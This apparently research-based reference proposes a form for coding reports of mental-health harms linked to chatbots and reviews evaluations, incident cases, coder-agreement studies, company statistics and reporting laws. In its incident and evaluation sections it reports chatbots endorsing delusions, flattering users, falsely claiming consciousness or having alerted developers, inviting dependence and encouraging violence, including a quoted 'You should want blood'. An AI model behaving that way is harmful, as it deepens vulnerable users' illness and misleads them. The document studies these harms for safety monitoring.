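Several research groups have proposed ways to classify chatbot harms, but not all of them separate outcome, chatbot behaviour and cause. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, by Markham, Remfry and colleagues, lists 11 groups of harm drawn from research and journalism. It includes emotional manipulation, a chatbot behaviour, in the same list as overdependency, an outcome for the user. If a companion bot manipulated a woman into depending on it, her case would fit both groups. The list is a reasonable survey of what can go wrong, but an analyst could not use it to find out whether manipulation leads to dependence.

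*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research project, separates 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts. The team surveyed adults who had experienced mental health problems and said a chatbot had affected them badly, and analysed 290 scenarios from 279 people. Two researchers drafted categories from about a quarter of the answers, four refined them, and the whole team agreed on the final list. The categories therefore fit these accounts well, but the team's agreement does not show that outsiders would apply them the same way.

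Some of the behaviours also depend on the user's opinion. For example, one participant complained that a chatbot favoured left-wing politicians. A coder can record that complaint but cannot check it without the conversation. Chandra and colleagues include likelihood in their definition of psychological risk, and a coder cannot estimate likelihood from a single report.

*Digital Adverse Events*, a 2026 preprint, is closest to drug safety practice. It covers negative outcomes "temporally associated" with the use of a digital system, whether or not the system caused them, and describes each on five axes: the kind of experience, the presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. The presumed mechanism is the weak point, because a coder who enters "sycophancy" for a man's delusion has blamed the chatbot before anyone has assessed whether it contributed.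 The preprint presents the axes as preliminary and leaves testing to future studies.

Participants in a Stanford workshop also wanted to distinguish harmful outcomes, the mechanisms behind them, and the social and developmental contexts that shape a user's experience, according to the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* page. They called for clearer taxonomies and more standardised measurement. Their distinction is a sound principle for designing a scheme, but no one has tried it as a set of codes on reports.

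Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed news stories using a template that recorded the type of outcome, its severity, the chatbot's behaviour and the journalist's language about cause. The template listed psychiatric hospitalisation as a type of outcome, alongside suicide and self-harm, so a man with delusions and a woman with depression who were both admitted to a psychiatric hospital would have the same outcome. Drug safety coders would instead enter the delusions and the depression as outcomes and record both admissions under seriousness.

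*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reduced 18 published cases to pairs of a chatbot's action and the person's outcome. A language model wrote the labels. One outcome label includes "reinforcement of delusional system", which puts a judgement about cause in the outcome field. The cases are still useful for checking coverage, because they include anorexia, depression and homicide, none of which fits the four main categories of chatbot harm.

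### The proposed form

The form below is this reference's own proposal, and no database has adopted or tested it. It separates outcomes, behaviours and contexts, as these schemes do, and adds fields from drug safety reports.

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Original account | The reporter's own words, unchanged |
| Outcome | One or more codes, each with the person's earlier state, later state and approximate dates |
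| Seriousness | Death, danger to life, hospital admission, lasting disability or another important medical event, with severity recorded separately |
| Other circumstances | Earlier illness, medicines, drugs, sleep and recent losses |
| Pattern of use | Purpose, first and last use, hours a day, longest session and changes over time |
| System and version | App, company, model or dates of use, and whether memory was on |
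| Chatbot behaviour | One or more codes, each marked "seen in a log" or "alleged" |
| Evidence source | News story, the person's or a relative's account, legal complaint, company statement, partial or complete chat log, or medical record |
| Causal grade | A WHO-UMC category, with the date and the assessor's training |

The outcome field has codes for psychosis, dependence and harmful drift, and for each state of suicidal thinking and self-harm. Coders enter these states with their dates so that software can identify escalation. The field also has a code for stopping treatment and another for distress after a company changes or withdraws a chatbot.

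The earlier state could be "no known illness", "passing thoughts of death" or "schizophrenia, stable on medication". Coders also need an "unknown" option, because an empty field could mean that the person had been well or that nobody asked.

### Codes for what the chatbot did

The best-tested codes for chatbot behaviour linked to delusions come from Moore and colleagues, who started with 53 codes for chat logs and reduced them to 28 over several rounds of trial coding. Three people who applied the final codes to the same messages reached moderate to substantial agreement, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.613. Software was less dependable for rare, sensitive messages. The researchers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that a language model marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it marked as violent. Software could help a database find passages in a long log, but a person should check them.

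*DelusionEval* turns 16 of these codes into a test for chatbots. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, the chatbot's relationship with the user, and whether it assists or discourages harm. The test uses 589 excerpts from real conversations. The chatbot receives each excerpt up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which another language model scores for the behaviour being tested.

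The results help show which codes are worth keeping. In excerpts chosen to test whether a model would endorse a delusion, GPT-4o did so in 36.7% of its replies and the newer GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. GPT-5.4 still affirmed or encouraged the user in 61.7% of its replies in the excerpts chosen to test that behaviour. The form leaves out a code for general encouragement because it would apply to so many harmless conversations that it would be little help in judging a product.

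The same test shows why the form covers memory as well as the model. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies that the researchers could trace to a model. When they ran it again on these conversations, 50.3% of its replies showed the delusional behaviours, compared with 86.2% of the originals. They expected a drop because they had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, but they suggest that it may also have had stored memories or hidden instructions that the test lacked. An investigator who tests the named model afterwards may therefore see safer replies than the user did.

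*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) covers harms beyond delusions. In its method, SIM-VAIL, a language model played a user with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or permission for a risky plan. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, another model scored the replies on 13 dimensions, including inviting users to depend on the chatbot, giving inappropriate medical advice and glorifying illness.

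A single underlying factor accounted for 62.4% of the variation in the 13 scores, which means many of these behaviours tend to rise and fall together. Someone reading a relative's two-paragraph account could hardly tell all 13 apart. Doctors also found it hard to judge harm from single exchanges. When 27 doctors rated how harmful a chatbot's replies were, the ratings of two doctors who read the same reply correlated at only 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match. The form therefore asks whether the chatbot did a specific thing and leaves out any overall rating of harm.

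The five codes for suicidal conversations (encouraging, supplying information, discouraging help, failing to respond and responding well) remain as they are. The form adds these:

| Behaviour | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed an implausible belief | It confirms that the user has a divine mission | *DelusionEval* and SIM-VAIL |
| Dismissed contrary evidence | It explains away a doctor's doubts | *DelusionEval* |
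| Claimed grand significance | It calls a user's theory a turning point in history | *DelusionEval* |
| Misrepresented itself | It claims to be conscious or to have alerted its developers | *DelusionEval* |
| Expressed love or invited dependence | It claims that only it understands the user | *DelusionEval* and SIM-VAIL |
| Undermined treatment | It advises the user to stop a prescribed medicine | SIM-VAIL |
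| Glorified or played down illness | It treats a week without sleep as a gift | SIM-VAIL |
| Encouraged or assisted violence | It approves of a plan to attack someone | *DelusionEval* and SIM-VAIL |

"Responding well" also covers a chatbot that challenges a false belief or discourages violence. If the source doesn't describe the chatbot's replies, the coder enters "unknown".

The form stores individual codes and leaves grouping to analysts, because groupings change. For example, Moore and colleagues counted a chatbot's claim to a unique connection with the user as sycophancy, while *DelusionEval*, by many of the same researchers, counts it under relationships. Weilnhammer and colleagues designed their dimensions to compare models and warn against using the scores to predict what will happen to individual users. The form therefore uses their names for the behaviours but not their scores.

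### The order of decisions

Coders should work through the form in a fixed order, so that the chatbot's replies do not influence how they classify the harm.

1. Find one identifiable person. File a study, a statistic or an account of an unspecified group as background evidence about the product.
2. Code the outcome from what happened to the person, never from what the chatbot said.
3. Reserve psychosis for a fixed belief, another psychotic symptom or a clinician's diagnosis of psychosis. If nobody knows how firmly the person held the belief, mark the code as provisional.
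4. Add every other outcome that applies, in order of date.
5. Use "other" for a recognisable harm without its own code, and name it, for example mania, an eating disorder or violence. Use "unclear" if the account does not show what the harm was.
6. Enter the seriousness, circumstances, pattern of use, system and evidence.
7. Code the chatbot's behaviour. If there is a log, a second coder who does not know the outcome should do this.
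8. Grade the chatbot's contribution last.

Step 2 matters most because a chatbot's words don't show whether the user was harmed. Suppose a chatbot tells two users that they are prophets. One laughs and posts a screenshot, while the other leaves his job to preach and accepts no argument against his mission. The chatbot behaved the same way with both, but only the second was harmed. If coders inferred a delusion from the chatbot's words, every chatbot that endorsed strange ideas would seem to produce psychosis, and researchers could not use the records to test whether endorsing such ideas has that effect. A person can also become deluded while a chatbot gives sensible replies, so sensible replies don't rule out a delusion.

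The "other" code is for well-defined harms that have no code of their own, and "unclear" is for reports too vague to classify. If a girl uses a chatbot to count calories and develops anorexia, the coder enters "other". If a father writes only that his daughter "hasn't been the same since she got that app", the coder enters "unclear" and asks him what changed. Keeping vague reports out of "other" makes it easier to spot patterns among the harms recorded there.

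### Splitting Incident 1106

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* combines accounts from March to June 2025 of chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions. It has one date, 13 June, although police had reportedly killed one of the people described in April. Software assigned it only one risk subdomain, "Overreliance and unsafe use". It lists the harmed parties as four named people, "ChatGPT users", "OpenAI users" and "Unnamed Copilot users".

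The entry has four source articles, one from the *New York Times* and three from the news site Futurism. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) reprints the opening of the *Times* article, which is about Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant. He used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he began discussing with it the theory that reality is a simulation. An excerpt in Longreads (2025) adds that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality.

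eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* summarises two other cases from the same article. Allyson, a mother of two, came to believe that ChatGPT put her in touch with Kael, a non-physical being whom she considered her true partner. Alexander Taylor, a Florida man with a history of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, became attached to an AI character called Juliet and was convinced that OpenAI had killed her. The other four people in the table come from Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025).

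| Person | Earlier state | Outcomes | Seriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Torres, 42 | No relevant illness | Psychosis (provisional); other: ketamine misuse | Unclear |
| Allyson | Unknown | Psychosis (provisional); other: violence | None reported |
| Alexander Taylor, 35 | Bipolar disorder and schizophrenia | Psychosis; other: violence | Death |
| Husband who asked about a construction project | No earlier mania or psychosis | Psychosis; suicide attempt (provisional) | Hospital admission |
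| Man in his early 40s with a new job | No earlier mental illness | Psychosis | Hospital admission |
| Woman in her late 30s writing an e-book | Bipolar disorder, managed with medication | Psychosis; stopped treatment; other: mania (provisional) | None reported |
| Copilot user in his early 30s | Schizophrenia, managed with medication | Stopped treatment; psychosis | Admission to a mental health facility |

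Torres's code is provisional because people can discuss the simulation theory without being deluded. ChatGPT's statement that the world had been built to contain him is evidence of the chatbot's behaviour, so the coder still needs to know how firmly he believed it. Allyson's belief may have been fixed. According to Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*, she physically attacked her husband, Andrew, when he confronted her. The attack led to domestic abuse charges, and the couple are divorcing. She told the *Times* that she was living a normal life while also "discovering interdimensional communication". Many people hold spiritual beliefs without being ill, so a coder would still want to know whether she could doubt hers.

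Incident 1106 lists Andrew as a harmed party alongside his wife, as if the chatbot had harmed both in the same way. On the form, he would have a linked record for the assault, with no psychiatric outcome.

Taylor's death belongs under seriousness. A coder should enter suicide as an outcome only if there is evidence that he meant to die. Futurism also describes an unnamed Florida man and quotes chat logs in which ChatGPT told him, "You should want blood." The details match Taylor's case, so the coder should add the quotation to Taylor's existing record as encouragement of violence, to avoid counting him twice.

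Two people stopped taking their medication, but Futurism does not report that a chatbot told either of them to. The coder would therefore record stopping treatment as an outcome in both cases and would not enter "undermined treatment" as a chatbot behaviour. The man's logs show Copilot declaring its love, agreeing to stay up late with him and affirming his delusions. Futurism's headline also needs care because it refers to people "involuntarily committed", but the man with the new job agreed to go to hospital after his wife called for help.

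Together, these articles and excerpts describe at least seven users. All seven have a psychosis code, though two of the codes are provisional. Three users were admitted to hospital or a similar facility, two stopped treatment and one died. None clearly meets the definition of dependence, although the label on their shared entry begins with "overreliance". Allyson might meet it if she kept relying on the chatbot for at least a month after the harm to her marriage began. The entry's other source articles describe more people, including the former husband of a mother of two, and each of them would need a separate record.

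For the three people with an earlier psychotic or bipolar illness, the timing makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but the illness could also explain what happened, so an assessor might choose "possible". The other four would be "conditional" until someone obtained chat logs or medical records. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre reviewed details of the Futurism cases and some conversations, and agreed that the people appeared to have a delusional psychosis. His opinion supports the outcome codes, but he had not examined them all as patients, so the coder should not record it as a clinician's diagnosis.

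### How well coders agreed on 185 accounts

The best available test of these fields is *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, which Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London completed in 2026. It uses accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report harm from chatbots, collected through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. The group removed identifying details before sharing the accounts. From 237 responses, the researchers removed duplicates, empty responses and those with too little detail. This left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand ones, most of them from close relatives and partners.

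Pairs of raters with clinical experience marked each item as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled their disagreements. Delusions were present in 102 accounts, with grandiose beliefs in 58 and persecutory beliefs in 35. The most common theme, in 47 of the 102, was a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, 105 described isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship, 39 a hospital admission and 31 the loss of a job.

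The researchers published the first two raters' agreement on each item, measured before the third rater stepped in. The last column gives the change to the proposed form that each result suggests.

| Item | Raw agreement | Kappa | What the form should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100.0% | 1.00 | Keep |
| Self-harm | 99.5% | 0.92 | Keep, and ask about intent separately |
| Loss of sleep | 93.5% | 0.80 | Keep |
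| Suicidal ideation | 96.8% | 0.77 | Keep |
| Hospital admission | 89.2% | 0.74 | Keep |
| Mania | 94.1% | 0.70 | Keep as provisional until a clinician confirms it |
| Intensive use | 82.7% | 0.59 | Ask for hours and longest session |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 | Ask how the person reacted to doubt |
| Addiction | 83.8% | 0.52 | Ask about attempts to stop and the harm that followed |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 73.5% | 0.52 | Count only with a log |
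| Chatbot encouraged harm | 83.8% | 0.44 | Count only with a log |
| First presentation of mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 | Leave to clinicians |
| Recovery | 77.8% | 0.35 | Record symptoms on a stated date |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 | Separate threats, attacks and arrests |

Raters agreed best on events that leave little room for interpretation, such as a death or a hospital stay. But the highest kappas were based on only four accounts of self-harm and four of death by suicide, so a few different ratings could have changed them considerably. Harm to others was also rare, with five cases, which helps explain why its kappa was only 0.27 despite raw agreement of 93.5%.

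The disagreement over delusions suggests that the form's most important code may be hard to apply reliably. The researchers point out that many accounts did not describe how firmly the person held a belief or whether they tested it against reality. Some of the disagreement may also have been between "present" and "possibly mentioned", which matters less than a disagreement between "present" and "absent". The form could help with both problems by asking, "What did the person do or say when someone questioned the belief?" The coder can then record the answer, and a clinician can decide the cases that remain doubtful.

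The raters had to judge the chatbot's behaviour mostly from what people remembered or had seen of someone else's chats. Their kappas of 0.44 and 0.52 are lower than the 0.613 that Moore and colleagues achieved when working from the messages themselves. The comparison is rough because the codes and statistics differ, but it supports collecting chat logs. If a report has no log, the form should record "the chatbot encouraged harm" as an allegation, and any count of chatbot behaviour should exclude it.

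### Questions that shape the answers

First-hand and second-hand accounts differed greatly, partly because the web form asked the two groups different questions. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 54.7% of first-hand accounts but 8.9% of second-hand ones, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. An analyst who missed this could conclude that the people in the second-hand accounts had mostly been healthy. Every version of the proposed form therefore has to ask about earlier illness.

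The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive. A belief in AI consciousness appeared in 45.6% of second-hand accounts and 16.8% of first-hand ones. The question may have prompted some of the second-hand answers, although people who still hold such a belief may also be less likely to report it as a harm. Another question was "What is the type of harm caused?", which implies a cause before anyone has examined the case. "What happened, and when?" would be better. The second-hand form also included the question "What is your gender?" without making clear whether "your" referred to the reporter or the affected person.

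Only 86 of the 185 accounts included the month and year when the harm began. Date fields should therefore accept entries such as "spring 2025" or "about a month after he lost his job", and coders should not reject a report because a date is missing. Classifying a case as escalating self-harm requires two dated descriptions of the person's state, so many such reports will remain provisional.

### What to leave to clinicians

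The low kappa for a first presentation of mental illness is understandable, because a relative may not know about an earlier episode at university, and early signs of psychosis are easy to mistake for stress. Coders should record only what the reporter knows, such as whether the person had ever had a diagnosis, taken psychiatric medication or been in hospital. A clinician with access to the medical history can decide whether this was a first episode or a relapse.

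Clinicians should also confirm mania, decide doubtful cases of psychosis and assign the causal grade. People without clinical training can code the rest, but the King's College London raters had clinical experience, so volunteers may agree less often even on the simpler items. The study's published ratings do not cover epistemic drift, the order in which a person's harms occurred, the model version or the causal grade, so it leaves those parts of the form untested.

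Clinicians could manage the work if they began with the most serious reports. In the King's College London sample, 39 accounts mentioned a hospital admission, three a suicide attempt and four a death by suicide. Some accounts may mention more than one of these, so together they make up at most 46 of the 185, or about a quarter. Clinicians should also see severe cases early when they meet no seriousness criterion, perhaps including those of some of the 17 people who had lost their homes.

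## Who files reports and what the law requires

A database can code only the cases that someone reports. Users, relatives, clinicians, lawyers, journalists and chatbot companies can report a harm, but each knows only part of what happened. A company can read the conversation but may not know what the user did next. A hospital doctor who treats the user seldom sees the conversation. The laws in force in December 2026 do little to combine what companies and doctors know.

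### What each reporter can see

| Reporter | Harms they can often see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dependence, and their own suicidal thoughts | Psychosis and drift, until these are over |
| Family and friends | Psychosis, self-harm, and dependence that disrupts home life | Hidden suicidal thoughts, and most of what the chatbot wrote |
| Clinician | Psychosis and self-harm that lead to treatment | Drift, and chatbot use that nobody asks about |
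| Court | Deaths and other grave harms, often with chat logs and medical records | Everyone who does not sue |
| Journalist | Deaths and striking delusions | Gradual dependence and drift |
| Company | Suicidal statements, delusional messages and hours of use | What happened away from the chatbot |

Users know better than anyone how often they have tried and failed to stop using a chatbot, so they are the best source on dependence. They may also be able to supply the chat log, unless they deleted it out of embarrassment after recovering.

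Relatives notice when someone stops sleeping or loses a job, and they may be the only people who can report a death. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI, have also campaigned for limits on chatbots, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026). But people can easily use a chatbot in secret, and a family may not learn of months of conversations until after the harm.

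Clinicians can recognise mania and know about medicines and earlier episodes. However, they meet only people who come for treatment.

A lawsuit can produce the fullest evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over its logs. But the evidence may never become public if the two sides settle. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over suicides and other harm to teenagers. Governments can also sue, as families do. A Wall Street Journal article in the AI Incident Database describes Florida as the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive.

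Journalists often find cases before anyone else does, but they depend on whoever agrees to talk to them.

Only the company has the conversations of users who never complain, along with the exact model version and the stored memories. But if a user who has been writing about suicide stops sending messages, the company cannot tell whether he recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

Reports from different people are therefore more useful together. Suppose a husband reports that his wife stopped sleeping on 3 May. Her psychiatrist knows that on 1 May she started taking steroids, which can cause psychosis. In the company's log, the chatbot first endorses her delusion on 6 May. None of the three could put these events in order alone, and an assessor who had only the log might blame the chatbot for an illness that had already begun.

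### OpenAI's weekly figures

The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a blog post from 27 October 2025.

| Subject | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible planning or intent | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan |
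| Emotional reliance | 0.15% show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to detect these conversations. They describe the signs of each problem and what good and bad replies look like. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they could change materially as its methods and users' behaviour change.

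The main difficulty is that the signs are rare, so even a small error rate matters. Among 100,000 users, 70 (0.07%) might really show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that finds 63 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users would flag about 163 people, most of them (about 100) wrongly. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to find more real cases. The post includes no error rates, so readers cannot judge whether the true shares are higher or lower than reported.

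The three shares of users can also overlap, because one person can show signs of more than one problem. The shares add up to 0.37%, but the share of users with at least one problem could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%. People outside the company also can't convert the weekly share into a yearly one, because they don't know how many of the same people are counted from week to week.

OpenAI's categories differ from the four harms defined in this reference. Its taxonomy classes isolated delusions as a less severe signal than psychosis, so the 0.07% may leave out people with a lone delusion, who make up many of the reported chatbot cases. Its emotional reliance category is close to dependence because it covers attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, but the published 0.15% refers only to "potentially heightened" attachment. The category does not cover people who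 rely on ChatGPT for their work. OpenAI gives no figure for epistemic drift.

The post also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI set these standards and measured its own product against them. Clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they had judged half of the replies undesirable, chance would have produced 50% agreement, and the midpoint of their range, 74%, would correspond to a kappa of only 0.48.

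Other companies have published less on this question. Mengesha and colleagues report that by May 2026 Google had released no comparable figure on suicidal conversations with Gemini. Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude conversations estimated how many could distort a user's beliefs, not how many users showed signs of illness. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with those it has already published, so a lower figure in a later year might not mean that fewer users were in trouble.

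### Legal duties in December 2026

| Law | What companies must do | Harm from general chatbots | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Report serious incidents to the EU AI Office | Some deaths and grave illnesses | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities | Usually outside it | The Act takes full effect in 2028 |
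| California, SB 243 | Report yearly totals of crisis referrals | Suicide and self-harm only | In force, but reports start in July 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Accept incident reports and keep some chat records | Children only | Most duties start in July 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Report catastrophic risks and security failures | Outside it | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Outside it | Starts in 2027 |
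| China, rules on human-like chatbots | File safety assessments and keep records of major risks | Only with ongoing emotional interaction | In force since July 2026 |

Article 55 applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU regards as a systemic risk. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Article 73 applies to systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. It does not usually cover general chatbots. Legislators amended the Act this year, and it so far applies only in part, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

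The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as death or serious harm to someone's health. A suicide or severe psychosis could therefore qualify, but drift and most dependence probably would not. Mengesha and colleagues criticize the definition for excluding many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

The words "leads to" may exclude still more incidents, because a chatbot company that believes its model played no part in a death, as OpenAI does in Raine's case, could conclude that it has nothing to report. Drug companies, by contrast, must report mere suspicions. Article 55 also applies only to the company that provides the model, so the maker of a small companion app that runs on another company's model has no duty under it. The Act doesn't require authorities to combine the reports they receive or publish them.

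California's SB 243 applies to "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that respond like a human, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. Companies may disagree, since a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with apps marketed as companions. Such definitions also matter outside California. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get some key products exempted.

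The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has required chatbot operators since 1 January 2026 to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data.

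A referral count is a poor measure of harm. If an app refers 1,000 users to a crisis line 20 times each, its count is 20,000. An app that never recognises a suicidal user has a count of zero and looks safer. The number of users would help readers interpret the totals, but the law limits the report to the listed items, so a company could not add it there even if it wanted to.

An earlier draft would have produced more useful data. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. The second count would still have needed careful interpretation, because a chatbot that asks a distressed user about suicidal thoughts may be doing the right thing.

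Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, adds protections for users under 18. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains two duties that could help investigators. Operators that allow child users will have to give anyone a public way to report a child safety incident to them. They will also have to keep chat records that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, in a usable form for at least three years. The record-keeping duty applies once an operator has alerted a parent or connected the child to a helpline because of an imminent threat, or knows that a child died or was seriously harmed because of the conversations.

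The two duties work best together, because a company may not learn of a death until a parent reports it. But the clause on incident reports does not require the operator to code them, count them or publish totals. The legislators' California State Senate press release, *A Victory for Children*, describes the reporting mechanism as "overseen by the Attorney General", so the state could perhaps ask for more. Neither duty covers adults, so neither would have applied to Ms. A or Allan Brooks.

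Mengesha and colleagues describe SB 53 and the RAISE Act as narrower still. Both laws apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models, and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. One suicide is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm, and so are a hundred if nobody connects them.

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, unless these also involve such interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Providers must not flatter users to the point of emotional dependence.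 If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and call a guardian or emergency contact.

A provider must also file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator before it launches a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the assessment must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, complaints, and crisis handling. Chinese regulators will therefore receive data on exposure that California has not asked for. However, if a provider discovers a major safety risk, Article 24 only requires it to act on the risk and keep records. Article 24 does not require a report on each person harmed, and the rules do not require publication of the assessments.

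Suppose a 30-year-old in Los Angeles is hospitalised this month with delusions that developed during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. None of the American laws above requires OpenAI, the hospital or anyone else to report the case. If the patient lived in Paris, OpenAI might have to report it, but only if it heard about the admission and accepted that its model had led to the illness.

### Why medical device reporting misses general chatbots

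American medical device makers must report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. That wording would suit chatbot cases well because it does not require proof that the product caused the harm. But the law defines medical devices by their intended use, and companies offer general chatbots for writing, coding, conversation and many other uses. As of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

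A company that sells a small app as a treatment for depression may have to report a suicide attempt, while a company whose general chatbot gives similar support to millions of people does not. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. In another survey, 32% of adults had used chatbots for health information. About 72% of that group had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider.

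The reporting duty for medical devices could be extended on its own to any chatbot with many users, whatever use its maker intended. This would be simpler than classifying every chatbot as a medical device, which would impose medical rules on a product that people mostly use for emails and homework.

### Privacy, lawsuits and workload

A chat log can contain far more private information than a drug report, including a user's sexual history, family quarrels and the names of other people. To address this, SB 243 bans companies from including any personal information in their reports. The ban protects users, but it prevents the state from matching a company's record with a hospital's or noticing that two reports concern the same person.

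Drug safety reporting takes a less drastic approach. A case needs only minimal details about the patient, and the FDA withholds the names of patients and of people who report voluntarily. A chatbot database could likewise publish only the codes and let a few trained staff read the full log. To obtain the log, it would still need consent from the user or, if the user has died, from whoever can legally act for them.

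Privacy law is an extra obstacle for doctors in the United States. It lets them send patient information to the FDA or a drug company without the patient's permission when the report concerns a product that the FDA regulates. The FDA does not regulate general chatbots, and a private incident database is not a public health authority. A doctor would therefore have to get the patient's permission or remove the identifying details, at least until a law names an official recipient for these reports.

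Companies also have reason to fear that a report will be used against them in court. Under FDA rules, a drug company's report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. A chatbot law could include a similar provision, which would let a company report a suspected harm without appearing to admit that its chatbot caused it. Families could still sue and demand the chat logs, as they should be able to.

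Voluntary reporting also makes more open companies look more dangerous than their competitors. The AI Incident Database recorded OpenAI's estimates as an incident and filed the company's blog post under it as a response. A company that publishes nothing avoids such an entry. Requiring every large provider to report on the same terms would remove this disadvantage.

Clinicians object that they already have too many forms. In the United States, doctors usually report drug side effects voluntarily, while the legal duty to report falls mainly on drug companies. Voluntary reporting misses many cases, but compulsory reporting might not be much better if busy doctors fill in the forms carelessly.

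A clinician reporting harm from a chatbot could supply only what the company cannot know: the outcome, its seriousness, and the patient's earlier illnesses and medicines. If the patient agreed, the report could include a reference number from the app, which the company would use to add the model version, the pattern of use and the chat log. Psychiatric services could start with deaths, suicide attempts and admissions for psychosis, where the few extra minutes spent reporting are easiest to justify.

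## From coded reports to a safety signal

Calculating rates of harm from coded reports requires knowing how many people used each chatbot. Drug regulators have the same problem, so they use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reports for one product with the mix for all the others. A chatbot with ten times as many users as another may attract ten times as many reports of every harm, but delusions should make up about the same share of each chatbot's reports. An unusually high share is a reason to look more closely at the product.

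### Comparing shares of reports

To check whether Chatbot A has unusually many reports of delusions, an analyst sorts every report in the database into one of four cells.

| | Delusion | Any other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give formulas for the usual measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares shares, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds:

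PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d))

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

Both ratios equal 1 when delusions make up the same share of each row. A common threshold for further investigation is a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chance alone would produce a chi-square statistic that large less than one time in 20.

Suppose Chatbot A has 200 reports, 40 of them about delusions, and all other products together have 600 reports, 30 of them about delusions:

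PRR = (40 / 200) / (30 / 600) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

ROR = (40 / 160) / (30 / 570) ≈ 4.75

The chi-square statistic is about 40, so the result easily passes the threshold.

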